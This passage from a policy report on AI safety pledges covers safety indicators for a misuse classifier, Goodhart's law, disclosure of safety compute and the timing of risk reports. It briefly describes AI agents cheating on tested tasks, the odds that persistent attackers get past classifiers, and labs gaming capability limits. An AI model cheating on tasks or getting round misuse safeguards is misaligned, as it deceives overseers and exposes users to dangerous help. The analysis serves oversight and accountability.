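Hopkins, a sociologist, argues that the distinction between leading and lagging indicators isn't clear even in HSE's own guide. He sorted the guide's indicators into three kinds and found that their labels changed with the definition used:

| Kind of measure | By HSE's formal definition | In most of HSE's examples | If "leading" means input and "lagging" means outcome |
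|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work, such as alarm tests done on schedule | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| Failures found by that work, such as alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Failures in use, such as alarms that don't sound when needed | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Hopkins thinks it matters less whether an indicator is leading or lagging than whether the event it counts is frequent enough to yield a meaningful rate. A whole industry can learn from its annual death rate, but a single plant may go many years without a death, and one death after a long gap doesn't prove that the plant has become more dangerous. The plant should count something more common, such as leaks, or failed tests if leaks are rare too. Hopkins would have companies move away from actual failures only as far as they must to find events that happen often enough.

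He gives the example of Chinese coal mines, where well over 10,000 miners a year were dying at the time. If the mines doubled their safety audits and just as many miners died, nobody would say that safety had improved.

Travers (2016), who co-wrote HSG254, largely agrees. In *Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator*, he says he has long argued against spending much time on the labels. He worries that companies looking for leading indicators end up measuring obscure things of little value. The measure of competence he met most often was the number of people who had attended a training course, which doesn't show whether any of them can do the job.

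Travers would rather companies paid attention to small failures. If liquid rises slightly past the level where a tank is supposed to stop filling, something has gone wrong with the filling system. This matters even if no alarm sounds, because the alarms might not work next time.

It is harder to establish whether leading indicators predict major accidents. Hopkins and Travers argue from individual accidents and their experience with companies, not from statistics across many plants. The rise in leaks before the Texas City explosion fits the theory, but a single case can't show how many other refineries had rising leaks and no explosion. Major accidents are also too rare for a single company to test its indicators against them. It can only check whether poor results come before smaller, more frequent releases. CCPS, the American chemical engineers' process safety centre, teaches something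 like this in its *Process Safety Metrics* workshop, where companies learn to test their Tier 3 and 4 indicators for "leading value". A drafter should likewise treat a new leading indicator for AI as a guess that the company will have to check against real failures.

### A worked example: a misuse classifier

Many AI companies use classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous requests from users and dangerous answers from the main model. The example below applies HSE's method to a classifier. The scheme and all its numbers are invented.

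| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A user gets practical help with making a biological weapon |
| Safeguard | A classifier that blocks such requests and answers |
| Desired outcome | No such help reaches a user |
| Lagging indicator | Dangerous answers found to have reached users each month, however the company learned of them |
| Leading indicators | Share of 1,000 new attacks that the classifier blocks each week; share of all traffic that passes through the classifier |
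| Tolerances | At least 97% of attacks blocked; all traffic covered; an investigation of every dangerous answer |
| Owner | The head of safeguards reports the figures; the company's top executives set the tolerances |

The attacks should change every week and come from people who don't work on the classifier. Otherwise the classifier's developers could train it on the attacks in the test.

The 97% tolerance assumes that the classifier normally blocks about 98% of these attacks. If the company set the tolerance at 98%, chance alone would put a classifier that was working normally below it in more than four weeks out of ten, and managers would soon start ignoring the alarms. At 97%, a false alarm would occur about once in a hundred weeks.

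A safeguard that blocks 98% of attacks can still fail against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of getting through at least once. The company would also need to detect and ban people who keep trying, and that safeguard should have its own pair of indicators.

The lagging indicator is the weak part of this scheme. A refinery can usually tell when it has spilled 500 kg of a substance, but a dangerous answer goes unnoticed until somebody reads it. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 random conversations and find no dangerous answers. Statistically, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. For a service with 100 million conversations a month, that would mean up to 30,000 dangerous answers a month. Reviewers would do better to focus on suspicious conversations, but they can't read those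 of customers whose data the company has promised not to keep.

This also makes HSE's diagnosis less reliable for AI. A chemical plant with poor leading indicators and few leaks may be measuring the wrong things, but an AI company with poor leading indicators and few recorded incidents may have failed to notice the incidents it had.

Some developers already have parts of such a system. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions measures a safeguard against a set tolerance, but its framework didn't pair the limit with a count of failures in real use. Anthropic's test of its automated jailbreak finder, described earlier, compared two ways of finding weaknesses but wasn't a regular check on whether the filters still worked. For lagging indicators, Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020 that developers share more information about AI incidents. California's SB 53 now requires reports of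 the most serious ones, but a dangerous answer that led to no harm would be closer to Tier 3 than Tier 1, and the company might never have to report it to anyone outside.

### Measures from outside the company

All the indicators in the example depend on the developer's own data. An outside organisation can't see what happens in real use, but it can run the same tests on every company's models.

Suppose an outside tester gave every company's AI agents the same 25 tasks and published how often each agent cheated. One developer's best model might cheat in 5% of runs and its cheaper model in 40%.

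In Hopkins's terms, these would be failures found by testing. They would share the main advantage of API's first two tiers, that one definition applies to everybody. The gap between the two models also shows why a pledge must specify which models it covers. A promise that "our models" will cheat in fewer than 10% of runs would be badly wrong about one of them, even though it would be true of the other.

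A developer that used such a test for a pledge would depend on the tester to keep running it and keep the tasks comparable. To handle this, the developer could name the version of the test and promise to publish results on both versions if the tester changes it. The tasks would also be artificial, and a low score on 25 of them couldn't rule out cheating in a situation that nobody thought to include.

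### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops working well once people use it as a target. Hopkins describes the same effect in safety, where attaching consequences to an indicator gives people a reason to manage the indicator instead of the risk.

He considers measures of safety work especially vulnerable to manipulation, because managers can improve them without lying. If a bonus depends on how many people complete a training course, the manager can shorten the course so that more people finish it, and nobody feels they have cheated. A manager would usually have to hide something to understate the number of equipment failures.

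According to guidance hosted by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, a focus on injury rates can lead staff not to report injuries, particularly when rewards depend on the figures. The Baker Panel thought that BP's system probably led to under-reporting of incidents and near misses. The panel's view is weaker evidence than a count of the missing reports would be, and the panel accepted that BP had made real progress on personal safety. Texas City therefore seems to be mainly a case of rewarding the wrong measure, with under-reporting as a further problem.

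Hopkins's preference for counting failures may not fully apply to AI. A refinery manager who ignores a fire is being dishonest, but an AI company can find fewer dangerous answers by assigning fewer reviewers, and it could present this as an ordinary budget decision. A pledge that sets a maximum number of dangerous answers gives the company a reason not to look for them.

A developer could game the leading indicator too. A classifier that blocked every question about biology would stop 100% of attacks, but it would also block harmless questions, such as those from students doing homework. The obvious remedy is to publish the share of harmless questions the classifier blocks.

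The definition of a failure needs the same care. When the Baker Panel recommended that BP count fires, it had to specify that soot inside a distillation tower counted as a fire but a burning rubbish bin in an office did not. An AI company would have to decide whether an answer counts as dangerous if it is partly wrong, or if the user could have found it in a library. It should decide this before it starts counting, because afterwards it will be tempted to settle borderline cases in its own favour.

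With these problems in mind, a pledge might commit the company to measuring and responding, without promising a low count:

> Each month we will publish the share of new attacks our biological weapons classifier blocked, the share of harmless biology questions it blocked, and the number of dangerous answers we found in real use. We will also say how many conversations we reviewed and how we chose them. If the classifier blocks less than 97% of attacks in any week, we will report this within seven days and explain our response.

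A serious drawback of this pledge is that the company could honour it while its classifier got steadily worse. But the public would find out, and the reviewers would have no reason to stop looking. Hopkins similarly suggests that when a measure of safety work gets worse inside a company, managers should first find out why, since the staff may lack the resources to do the work properly, and a penalty would only encourage them to improve the number.

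### Perplexity as a limit on AI

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could have far larger consequences than a bonus. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested it as the yardstick for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for these limits on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that AI labs would agree on the limits together and would need safeguards in place before each step up.

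To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage one word or word fragment at a time and records the probability it assigned to each one that actually came next. For a passage of *N* fragments with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is:

> Perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*N*)

If a model gives three successive fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

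The measure has some advantages for a shared limit. It is a single number, testers can calculate it without judging the quality of answers, and it has no pass mark that every new model soon reaches.

But a model's abilities depend on more than how well it predicts text. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a model on tasks by rewarding success, which can make it more capable without lowering its perplexity.

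Goodhart's law suggests how labs might exploit this. A lab close to the limit could stop improving its model's text prediction and work on reinforcement learning or better tools instead. The model might become much better at writing software or planning an attack while its perplexity stayed the same. Labs would then appear to be keeping to the limit, but perplexity would be a worse guide to capability than before they agreed to the limit.

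Even if the labs found a capability measure that nobody could game, it would not measure safety. Perplexity is more like the amount of petrol in a storage tank than the condition of the tank's valves. The amount matters because a fuller tank needs better safeguards, and a rise in measured capability could reasonably trigger stronger safeguards too. But a lab that wanted to pass one of OpenAI's proposed limits would still need evidence other than its perplexity score to show that its safeguards worked.

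## Disclosing inputs: compute, staff and money spent on safety

Good safety indicators take years to develop, but a company can already count what it puts into safety work. It can publish how many safety researchers it has, how much computing power (compute) they use and what they cost. The company controls these inputs, so it has few excuses for missing a target it chose.

### Who has asked for input figures

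In the May 2024 *Science* article *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

Two months later, five members of the US Senate (2024) asked OpenAI whether it would honour its promise to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what the real percentage was. The second question was better, because a company can answer "yes" to the first without giving a number.

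Researchers made more detailed proposals in 2026. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its safety roadmap, and thought this would be fairly cheap. A minimum for each goal could be too rigid, though. It might have stopped Anthropic from reassigning staff from its extreme-security prototype in May, whereas a combined minimum would have let the company move people between goals.

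Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. The pseudonymous blogger ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, wants developers to use 25% of their compute for safety by the time their models reach 205 points on ECI, a capability score from the research organisation Epoch AI. The strongest public model at the time of a recent major hack had 169 points.

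ptd took the 25% from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of the capital cost. The 205 points come from comparing the damage done by the worst nuclear disaster with that done by the hack, and assuming that danger doubles every five points. ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison is also weak because a plant's builders pay for equipment that they know how to make, while AI safety researchers are still looking for methods that work. But linking the share to capability does at least avoid relying on a calendar date.

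### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published in July 2023, announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. The promise looked far more precise than the White House commitments of the same month because it included a number, a period and a purpose.

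OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Half a dozen sources told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received anything close to 20%. The company set compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute coming in the fourth. "Secured to date" referred to the computing capacity OpenAI had in July 2023, while "over the next four years" referred to the use of that capacity over time, and OpenAI's announcement didn't explain how to convert a share of capacity into an amount of use.

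The word "secured" is also unclear. A company that has signed a contract for compute in a data centre opening in two years has arguably secured that compute already, though nobody can use it yet.

These readings differ greatly when a company is growing fast. If the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its total capacity tripled every year, the company would use 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units over four years.

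| Reading of the promise | Units for safety over four years | Share of the four-year total | Share in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 capacity every year | 80 | 2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 capacity every year | 20 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1% of the 2023 capacity for three years, then 17% | 20 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 20% of each year's total | 800 | 20% | 20% |

For the first two readings, the general formula is:

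> Share of total = *f* × *n* × (*g* − 1) ÷ (*gⁿ* − 1)

Here *f* is the yearly fraction of the original capacity, *n* is the number of years and *g* is the yearly growth factor. If capacity only doubled each year, the first reading would give 5.3% and the second 1.3%. The growth rates are illustrative, but Epoch AI confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole.

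Many people outside the company seem to have understood the promise as something like the last row of the table. The South China Morning Post described it as a fifth of "the compute power it has secured over the next four years", leaving out "to date". The senators wrote of 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources", and BNN Bloomberg (2024) used nearly the same words to summarise the company's reply. In that reply, OpenAI referred to "the computing resources we had secured", which is consistent with a much smaller amount. On the figures above, the senators could have been expecting 40 times as much compute as the company thought it had promised.

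OpenAI's reply also changed what the compute was for. In its 2023 announcement, the company promised the compute to "superintelligence alignment" and said the new team's work would be in addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. A year later, it told the senators that the commitment covered safety efforts across the company. If work on ChatGPT's safeguards counts toward the target, OpenAI may have met much of it with work it was already doing.

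It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the promise, and outsiders can't settle that without compute figures for each year. The announcement committed the compute to a problem, not to one team, and OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". The four years run until July 2027, so the company could still claim that most of the compute is to come. But it had called the team its "chief basic research bet", and giving that team too little compute is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the promise.

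OpenAI could have avoided most of this confusion by choosing between a share and a fixed amount:

> **Share:** Every quarter until June 2027, we will use at least 20% of our research compute for superintelligence alignment.
>
> **Fixed amount:** By June 2027, we will use at least 40 million chip-hours for superintelligence alignment, including at least 10 million each year.

The 40 million figure is invented. A pledged share of compute grows with the company, and a late data centre doesn't excuse missing the pledge, because the delay also reduces the amount of compute the company has to provide. A fixed amount lets researchers plan around a known budget, but it may become trivial if the company grows quickly. With either kind of pledge, the Superalignment team would have known how much compute it could ask for.

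### How one company could report four different shares

Even an honest company has to decide what to count. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish reports of how they divide their compute. In their invented example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes its models more capable, 4% for other research, 19% for serving customers, 2% for serving customers while also producing training data, and 4% for misuse classifiers. The remaining 7% is idle.

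If we treat the "other research" as safety research, the company could truthfully publish any of these figures:

| What counts as safety | What it is divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research | All research compute | 6% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Safety research and classifiers | Research compute and classifiers | 11% |

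On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI used about 12%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes such figures as a way for the public to follow AI development, and says the company expects them to change if developers coordinate to slow down.

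The 6% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%, which referred to a past stock of compute, or with Bengio's third, which referred to money. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic also cautioned that the share doesn't show its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. This is a fair point, but it also suits a company with a low share.

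A single week is also a small sample. If safety researchers use 6 out of 100 units of compute in a normal week and a large training run adds another 100, their share falls to 3% even though they use as much as before. A company that chose which week to report could pick one without a large training run.

The choice of denominator also affects what a company has to give up. If it divides safety compute by research compute alone, it can raise its safety share by moving chips from capability research to serving customers, without doing any more safety research. Dividing by all compute prevents this, but then the share falls whenever the company gains customers.

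Gan, an economist, modelled whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays more powerful models, which gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait for better services. Under Gan's main assumptions, taking it from customers and using more of it early cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Those numbers depend on assumptions about how much each unit of compute improves safety, which nobody has measured, so they are poor support for devoting any particular share of compute to safety.

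Gan's result on timing is more useful to someone drafting a pledge. Among the fixed shares tested in the model, committing to one before anyone knew which safety methods would work had little downside, except when the safety work also made models more capable.

### A definition of the safety share

Work that serves both safety and capabilities is the hardest to classify. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder to relabel capability research as safety research, but it may discourage valuable safety work that happens to improve a company's products.

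Reporting dual-purpose work on a separate line would make a company's reported safety share depend less on how it defines safety work. Suppose a company uses 6% of its research compute for safety alone, 14% for work that advances both safety and capabilities, and 80% for capabilities alone. It could report a safety share of 20% under a loose definition or 6% under a strict one. If it publishes all three numbers, readers can apply either definition.

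A full definition might look like this:

| Part | Definition | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Compute used for research intended to reduce severe risks from AI, with no significant expected gain in capability | Counting ordinary product work |
| Denominator | All compute used for AI research and development, on owned and rented chips, including work by AI agents | Leaving out part of the total |
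| Period | Every full quarter | Choosing a favourable week |
| Dual-purpose work | A separate line, outside the safety share | Reaching a target by relabelling |
| Attestation | A named executive signs the figures, and an outside auditor with access to the usage logs checks them | Relying on the company's word |

The denominator is compute used rather than compute owned because some developers rent most of their capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) makes this distinction. The company should also report its misuse classifiers separately, since they are a safeguard but not research.

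Chips vary in power, so an hour on an old chip shouldn't count the same as an hour on a new one. Dean and Larsen suggest converting everything into hours on a standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100, and publishing the conversion rates. In their scheme, companies log who ran each research job, on which chips, and with what code and data. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs into categories. Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the totals, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it counted as non-capability work. It picks these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen.

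The sample is a good idea because readers can judge the labels for themselves. If several of the 30 projects look like product development, the share is probably inflated.

The authors accept that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than the whole safety research budget in their example, so the method may suit high limits on capability research better than low minimums for safety.

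A compute share should also appear next to a staff figure, since each omits resources that the other measures. The Superalignment team had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it, and a headcount would not have shown that they lacked compute. A compute share reflects little of the work of security engineers, who may need few chips. The staff figure could be the number of full-time posts, with people who split their time counted in proportion to their safety work.

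A spending figure covers both compute and staff, but it is easier to adjust than separate figures for each. A developer that owns its chips has to decide how much to charge its own safety team for using them, and a higher price makes the safety budget look bigger.

### The objections to publishing inputs

Devoting a large share of resources to safety, like having a large security budget, may achieve little. A company might waste compute on purpose, by running large, pointless experiments in the last week of a quarter to reach its minimum. The published project descriptions would help expose this, but a minimum share still rewards research that uses more compute. A company might therefore do better to promise only to publish its share at first, and to set a minimum once it has a year or two of figures.

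Goodhart's law applies here too, because a target gives staff a reason to stretch the definition of safety work. Dean and Larsen warn that this can happen without deliberate deception. They want companies to report where false statements carry penalties, ideally in financial disclosures. Executives legally responsible for a number would have a strong reason to check it internally.

Commercial secrecy is a serious objection to publishing even percentages, which reveal little on their own. Outsiders already estimate how much compute the leading developers use, and a rival could combine such an estimate with a published breakdown to work out roughly how much compute a company devotes to its next model.

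Anthropic evidently thought it could safely publish its 6% figure. It was more guarded about METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which important ones relied on redacted evidence.

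An auditor could see the logs behind a company's input figures, and the public could see only the figures. A company that considers even the figures too sensitive could file the exact share devoted to safety confidentially with a regulator and publish a range, such as 5–10%. Because a company could cut its share from 10% to 5% without leaving that range, it should also have to say whether the share rose or fell, and by roughly how much.

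## Deciding when progress reports are due

A company has to say when it will disclose information, as well as what it will disclose. Wang and colleagues wanted a single report six months after signing, but most safety pledges run for years and need a series of reports. A developer can publish these on fixed dates, after a trigger such as a model release, or both.

### Calendar dates and triggers

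The most common trigger for a report is a model release, as with system cards, which give readers fresh evidence when a model reaches the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, gives the results of pre-release tests, including tests of how far the model could help with chemical and biological weapons or with AI research.

But a duty to report on releases doesn't cover a model that the company uses only internally. Such a model can still be dangerous, since somebody could steal it or it could sabotage the research it works on. The reports also stop if the releases stop. Eadicicco reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. If Anthropic had to report only on releases, the public would now hear nothing about its newest models, even though the company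 thought they called for extra caution.

A report due on a fixed date comes out even when the company has nothing to launch, and it can cover events unrelated to any release, such as a broken safeguard. Shared dates let readers compare companies at the same point in time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same period, from 16 February to 16 March.

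The drawback is that a calendar report can be stale on arrival. The company needs a cut-off date for its facts and then some weeks to write them up, and after that readers have to wait for the next report:

> Greatest age of the public's information = time between reports + time from cut-off to publication

If reports come out every six months and each takes a month to write, the facts readers rely on will be seven months old just before the next report appears. Reporting every three months reduces that age to four months.

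| Schedule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Internal models, failed safeguards, slow progress towards a goal | Anything after the cut-off date, until the next report |
| Release trigger | Each public model, while the evidence is fresh | Internal models, and failures between releases |
| Both | Most of the above | Events that the company considers too minor to set off the trigger |

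### Anthropic's three-month interval

Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. This deadline applied to tests rather than public reports, but it shows how a reporting interval can be too short for the work involved. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. It said its teams had used the time to improve their "elicitation", the techniques for getting a model's best performance. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

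The move from three months to six may have been a sensible correction. Anthropic explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the three-month interval forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. It also admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A test without these techniques can make a dangerous model look safe, so testing well twice a year may be more useful than testing poorly four times. The new rule also required a new assessment before the six months were up if "effective compute", which combines training computation with gains in efficiency, increased fourfold.

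A sceptic would answer that a company that is three days late needs a grace period of a week or two, and that Anthropic gave itself three more months. Outsiders have only its word that the delay improved the tests. In the same revision, it also replaced some of its numerical rules with general ones, including a requirement to spend 1% of compute on elicitation. One of the two lessons it drew from its first year was that its policies needed more flexibility. (The other was that it should track its own compliance better.)

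The three-day delay is a poor argument for the longer interval, but the quality of the tests is a good one. A grace period would have excused the delay without helping teams that had to start the next round soon after finishing the last. Still, Anthropic could have kept a short set of tests every three months and moved only the full assessment to six. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but argues that the bar for loosening them should be much higher and that companies should accept some real disadvantages before they change a rule. By that standard, Anthropic should have published more evidence that a year of three-month rounds had harmed its testing.

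### The Risk Reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required a Risk Report every three to six months and "off-cycle" updates when certain events occur. Few readers would complain about an early report, so the effective deadline is six months.

Each report must cover all of Anthropic's public models. It must also cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those already reported, either because they might act against the company's intentions or because they could automate research. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that does large-scale research without supervision.

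For each kind of catastrophic risk, the company must present its evidence on what the models can do, describe its safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It must also explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks, and review safeguards that changed since the last report, decisions to use new models internally, and any roadmap goals it missed.

An off-cycle update is due when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. For an internal model, the update is due within 30 days of the day Anthropic *determines* that the model poses significantly greater risks. The company could therefore use a model for weeks before the 30 days begin.

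Anthropic has also narrowed this trigger. Under the February text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an internal model that added significantly to the risk of chemical or biological weapons could also trigger an update. By July, only misalignment and automated research counted. This makes some sense because outsiders can't ask an internal model for help, though a thief or a dishonest employee could.

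Anthropic can redact the public version for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from spreading. Since July it has had to acknowledge each redaction, and it aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees must see the full text. Outside review is required only in some cases.

Anthropic has published two Risk Reports, both on time, though that is a short record. The first came out in February. The second came out on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It was due by 24 August, counting from 24 February, when the policy took effect. The third is due by 14 February 2027.

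### What the reports revealed, and how quickly they aged

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) said it would add to the system cards by discussing safeguards as well as models, considering the company's activities as a whole, and giving an overall verdict on each risk. The August report better showed why such reports are useful, because it contained news that no model release would have prompted the company to publish.

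One item was Model 2, which the company uses only internally and is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its best public model at the time. Another was a broken safeguard. The company had left its bioweapon filters off on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters were off for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the security findings.

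Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. But it had overlooked these platforms in its February report, so it later changed that report's rating from "very low" to "low". thezvi, who had been sceptical of the reports, concluded that Anthropic was disclosing a lot that it did not have to, assuming it had not left out the worst.

But the wait for the next report can be long. The August report also described a second failure on the same platforms, which an outsider had pointed out in April. A pledge could require a separate report whenever someone discovers that a safeguard has failed, with a short delay to allow for repairs.

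Both reports also went out of date quickly. The February report focused on Claude Opus 4.6. When METR (2026) published its reviews of one section on 8 May, its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the analysis did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. thezvi describes the improvement between those two models as several release cycles' worth.

The August report describes the situation on 15 July, 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap the policy permits. Anthropic introduced this allowance only on 8 July, and before that a report had to cover every model that was public on the day it appeared. The company wanted to avoid adding recent changes at short notice, which is reasonable for a 186-page document. thezvi remarks that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now "seems like quite a while".

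Outside reviews took longer still. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November, nearly four months after the cut-off. The reviewers agreed that the risk in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Readers would have needed that warning in the summer to act on it.

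### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Anthropic designed the Risk Report for itself, so other companies' reports don't have to match it. The G7 countries have tried a common reporting format. Their Hiroshima Process, begun in 2023 under Japan's presidency, produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a voluntary framework for companies to report how they apply the code.

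Participants answer a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as identifying risks, information security, marking AI-generated content and safety research. The OECD publishes the answers and expects companies to update them every year. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms, took part in the first round in spring 2025.

A shared questionnaire makes it easy to find what two companies wrote on the same subject. But many of the questions ask how a company does something, such as define and classify risks, and each company answers in its own words. One may describe a detailed procedure and another a general intention, and neither has to give figures that readers could compare. A company whose methods haven't changed could submit almost the same text every year without saying whether it had made progress.

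The OECD doesn't audit the answers, and companies that don't take part face no penalty. A yearly cycle is also slow for AI. A company that updated its answers each April would have described Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, only when Mythos Preview had already overtaken it or was about to. The framework is better suited to describing a company's general approach than to checking a dated pledge.

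### Choosing the interval and the questions

The right interval depends on how long the information takes to collect. A company can report in an afternoon whether it met a goal, but a good test of a model's dangerous capabilities may take months. The two can therefore follow different schedules, with a developer publishing, for example, a two-page update every three months and a full assessment every six. This would also have eased Anthropic's problem in 2024.

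The main argument against frequent reports is the staff time they take. As an invented example, suppose a full assessment takes eight people six weeks. Two a year would take 96 person-weeks, or about two full-time posts, and four would take about four posts. A large developer has enough staff for either schedule, but the people who write the reports would often otherwise be improving the tests or safeguards. A small developer might have only a few such people, so it could reasonably publish one full assessment a year and rely on short updates in between.

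Each report should answer the same questions as the last. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons between its two Risk Reports. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes near the start, which helps, but readers also need the new evidence judged by the old thresholds.

A short update could answer five questions:

1. Which models were in use on the cut-off date, including internal ones?
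2. What is the status of each goal: met, partly met, missed, withdrawn, in progress or no progress?
3. What are the latest figures for each published measure?
4. Which safeguards failed or changed, when did this start, and when did the company notice?
5. What in the previous report was wrong?

The list of statuses needs to include "no progress" because when a report leaves out a goal, readers can't tell whether the company has dropped it, forgotten it or had nothing to add. Many corporate climate targets disappeared this way. Requiring a status for every goal should also ease any fear of bad press for admitting to having done nothing, since one "no progress" among several statuses looks fairly ordinary and a missing status looks worse.

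The trigger for internal models also needs a measure, and a single score may not be enough. According to thezvi, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could replace Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. A trigger based on the general index could have missed the ability that matters most in a model used for research.

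A pledge that combines these pieces might read:

> We will publish answers to the five questions above on the 15th of January, April, July and October, current to within 15 days of publication. Each January and July we will add a full risk assessment. We may publish an assessment up to 21 days late if we announce the delay and the reason before it is due. We will also assess any new model that scores higher than every model we have assessed on either of two named tests, one of general capability and one of AI research. We will publish that assessment within 30 days of first using the model for our own work, whether or not we plan to release the model.

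The 21 days would have covered Anthropic's three-day delay without any change to the interval. A company that considers 30 days too short to assess a new model properly could publish a preliminary assessment by the deadline, mark which tests are unfinished, and report their results in the next quarterly update.

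## Writing publication duties into law: California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required AI developers to publish safety documents on a legal timetable since 1 January 2026. Anthropic extended the testing interval in its own policy from three months to six after finding three too short, but a company cannot rewrite a deadline set by statute. The law also makes a large developer's safety framework binding, although the developer still decides what to put in it.

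### Who has to publish what, and when

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. Other frontier developers have only a few. A start-up with $300 million in revenue that trained a model above the 10^26-operation threshold would have to publish some basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework.

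| When | Duty | Who | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At all times | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | The public |
| By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add their risk assessments | The public |
| Within 24 hours of discovering an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority, such as the police | All frontier developers | That authority |
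| Within 15 days of discovering any critical safety incident | Report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | The state |
| Within 30 days of a material change to the framework | Publish the new version and the reasons | Large developers | The public |
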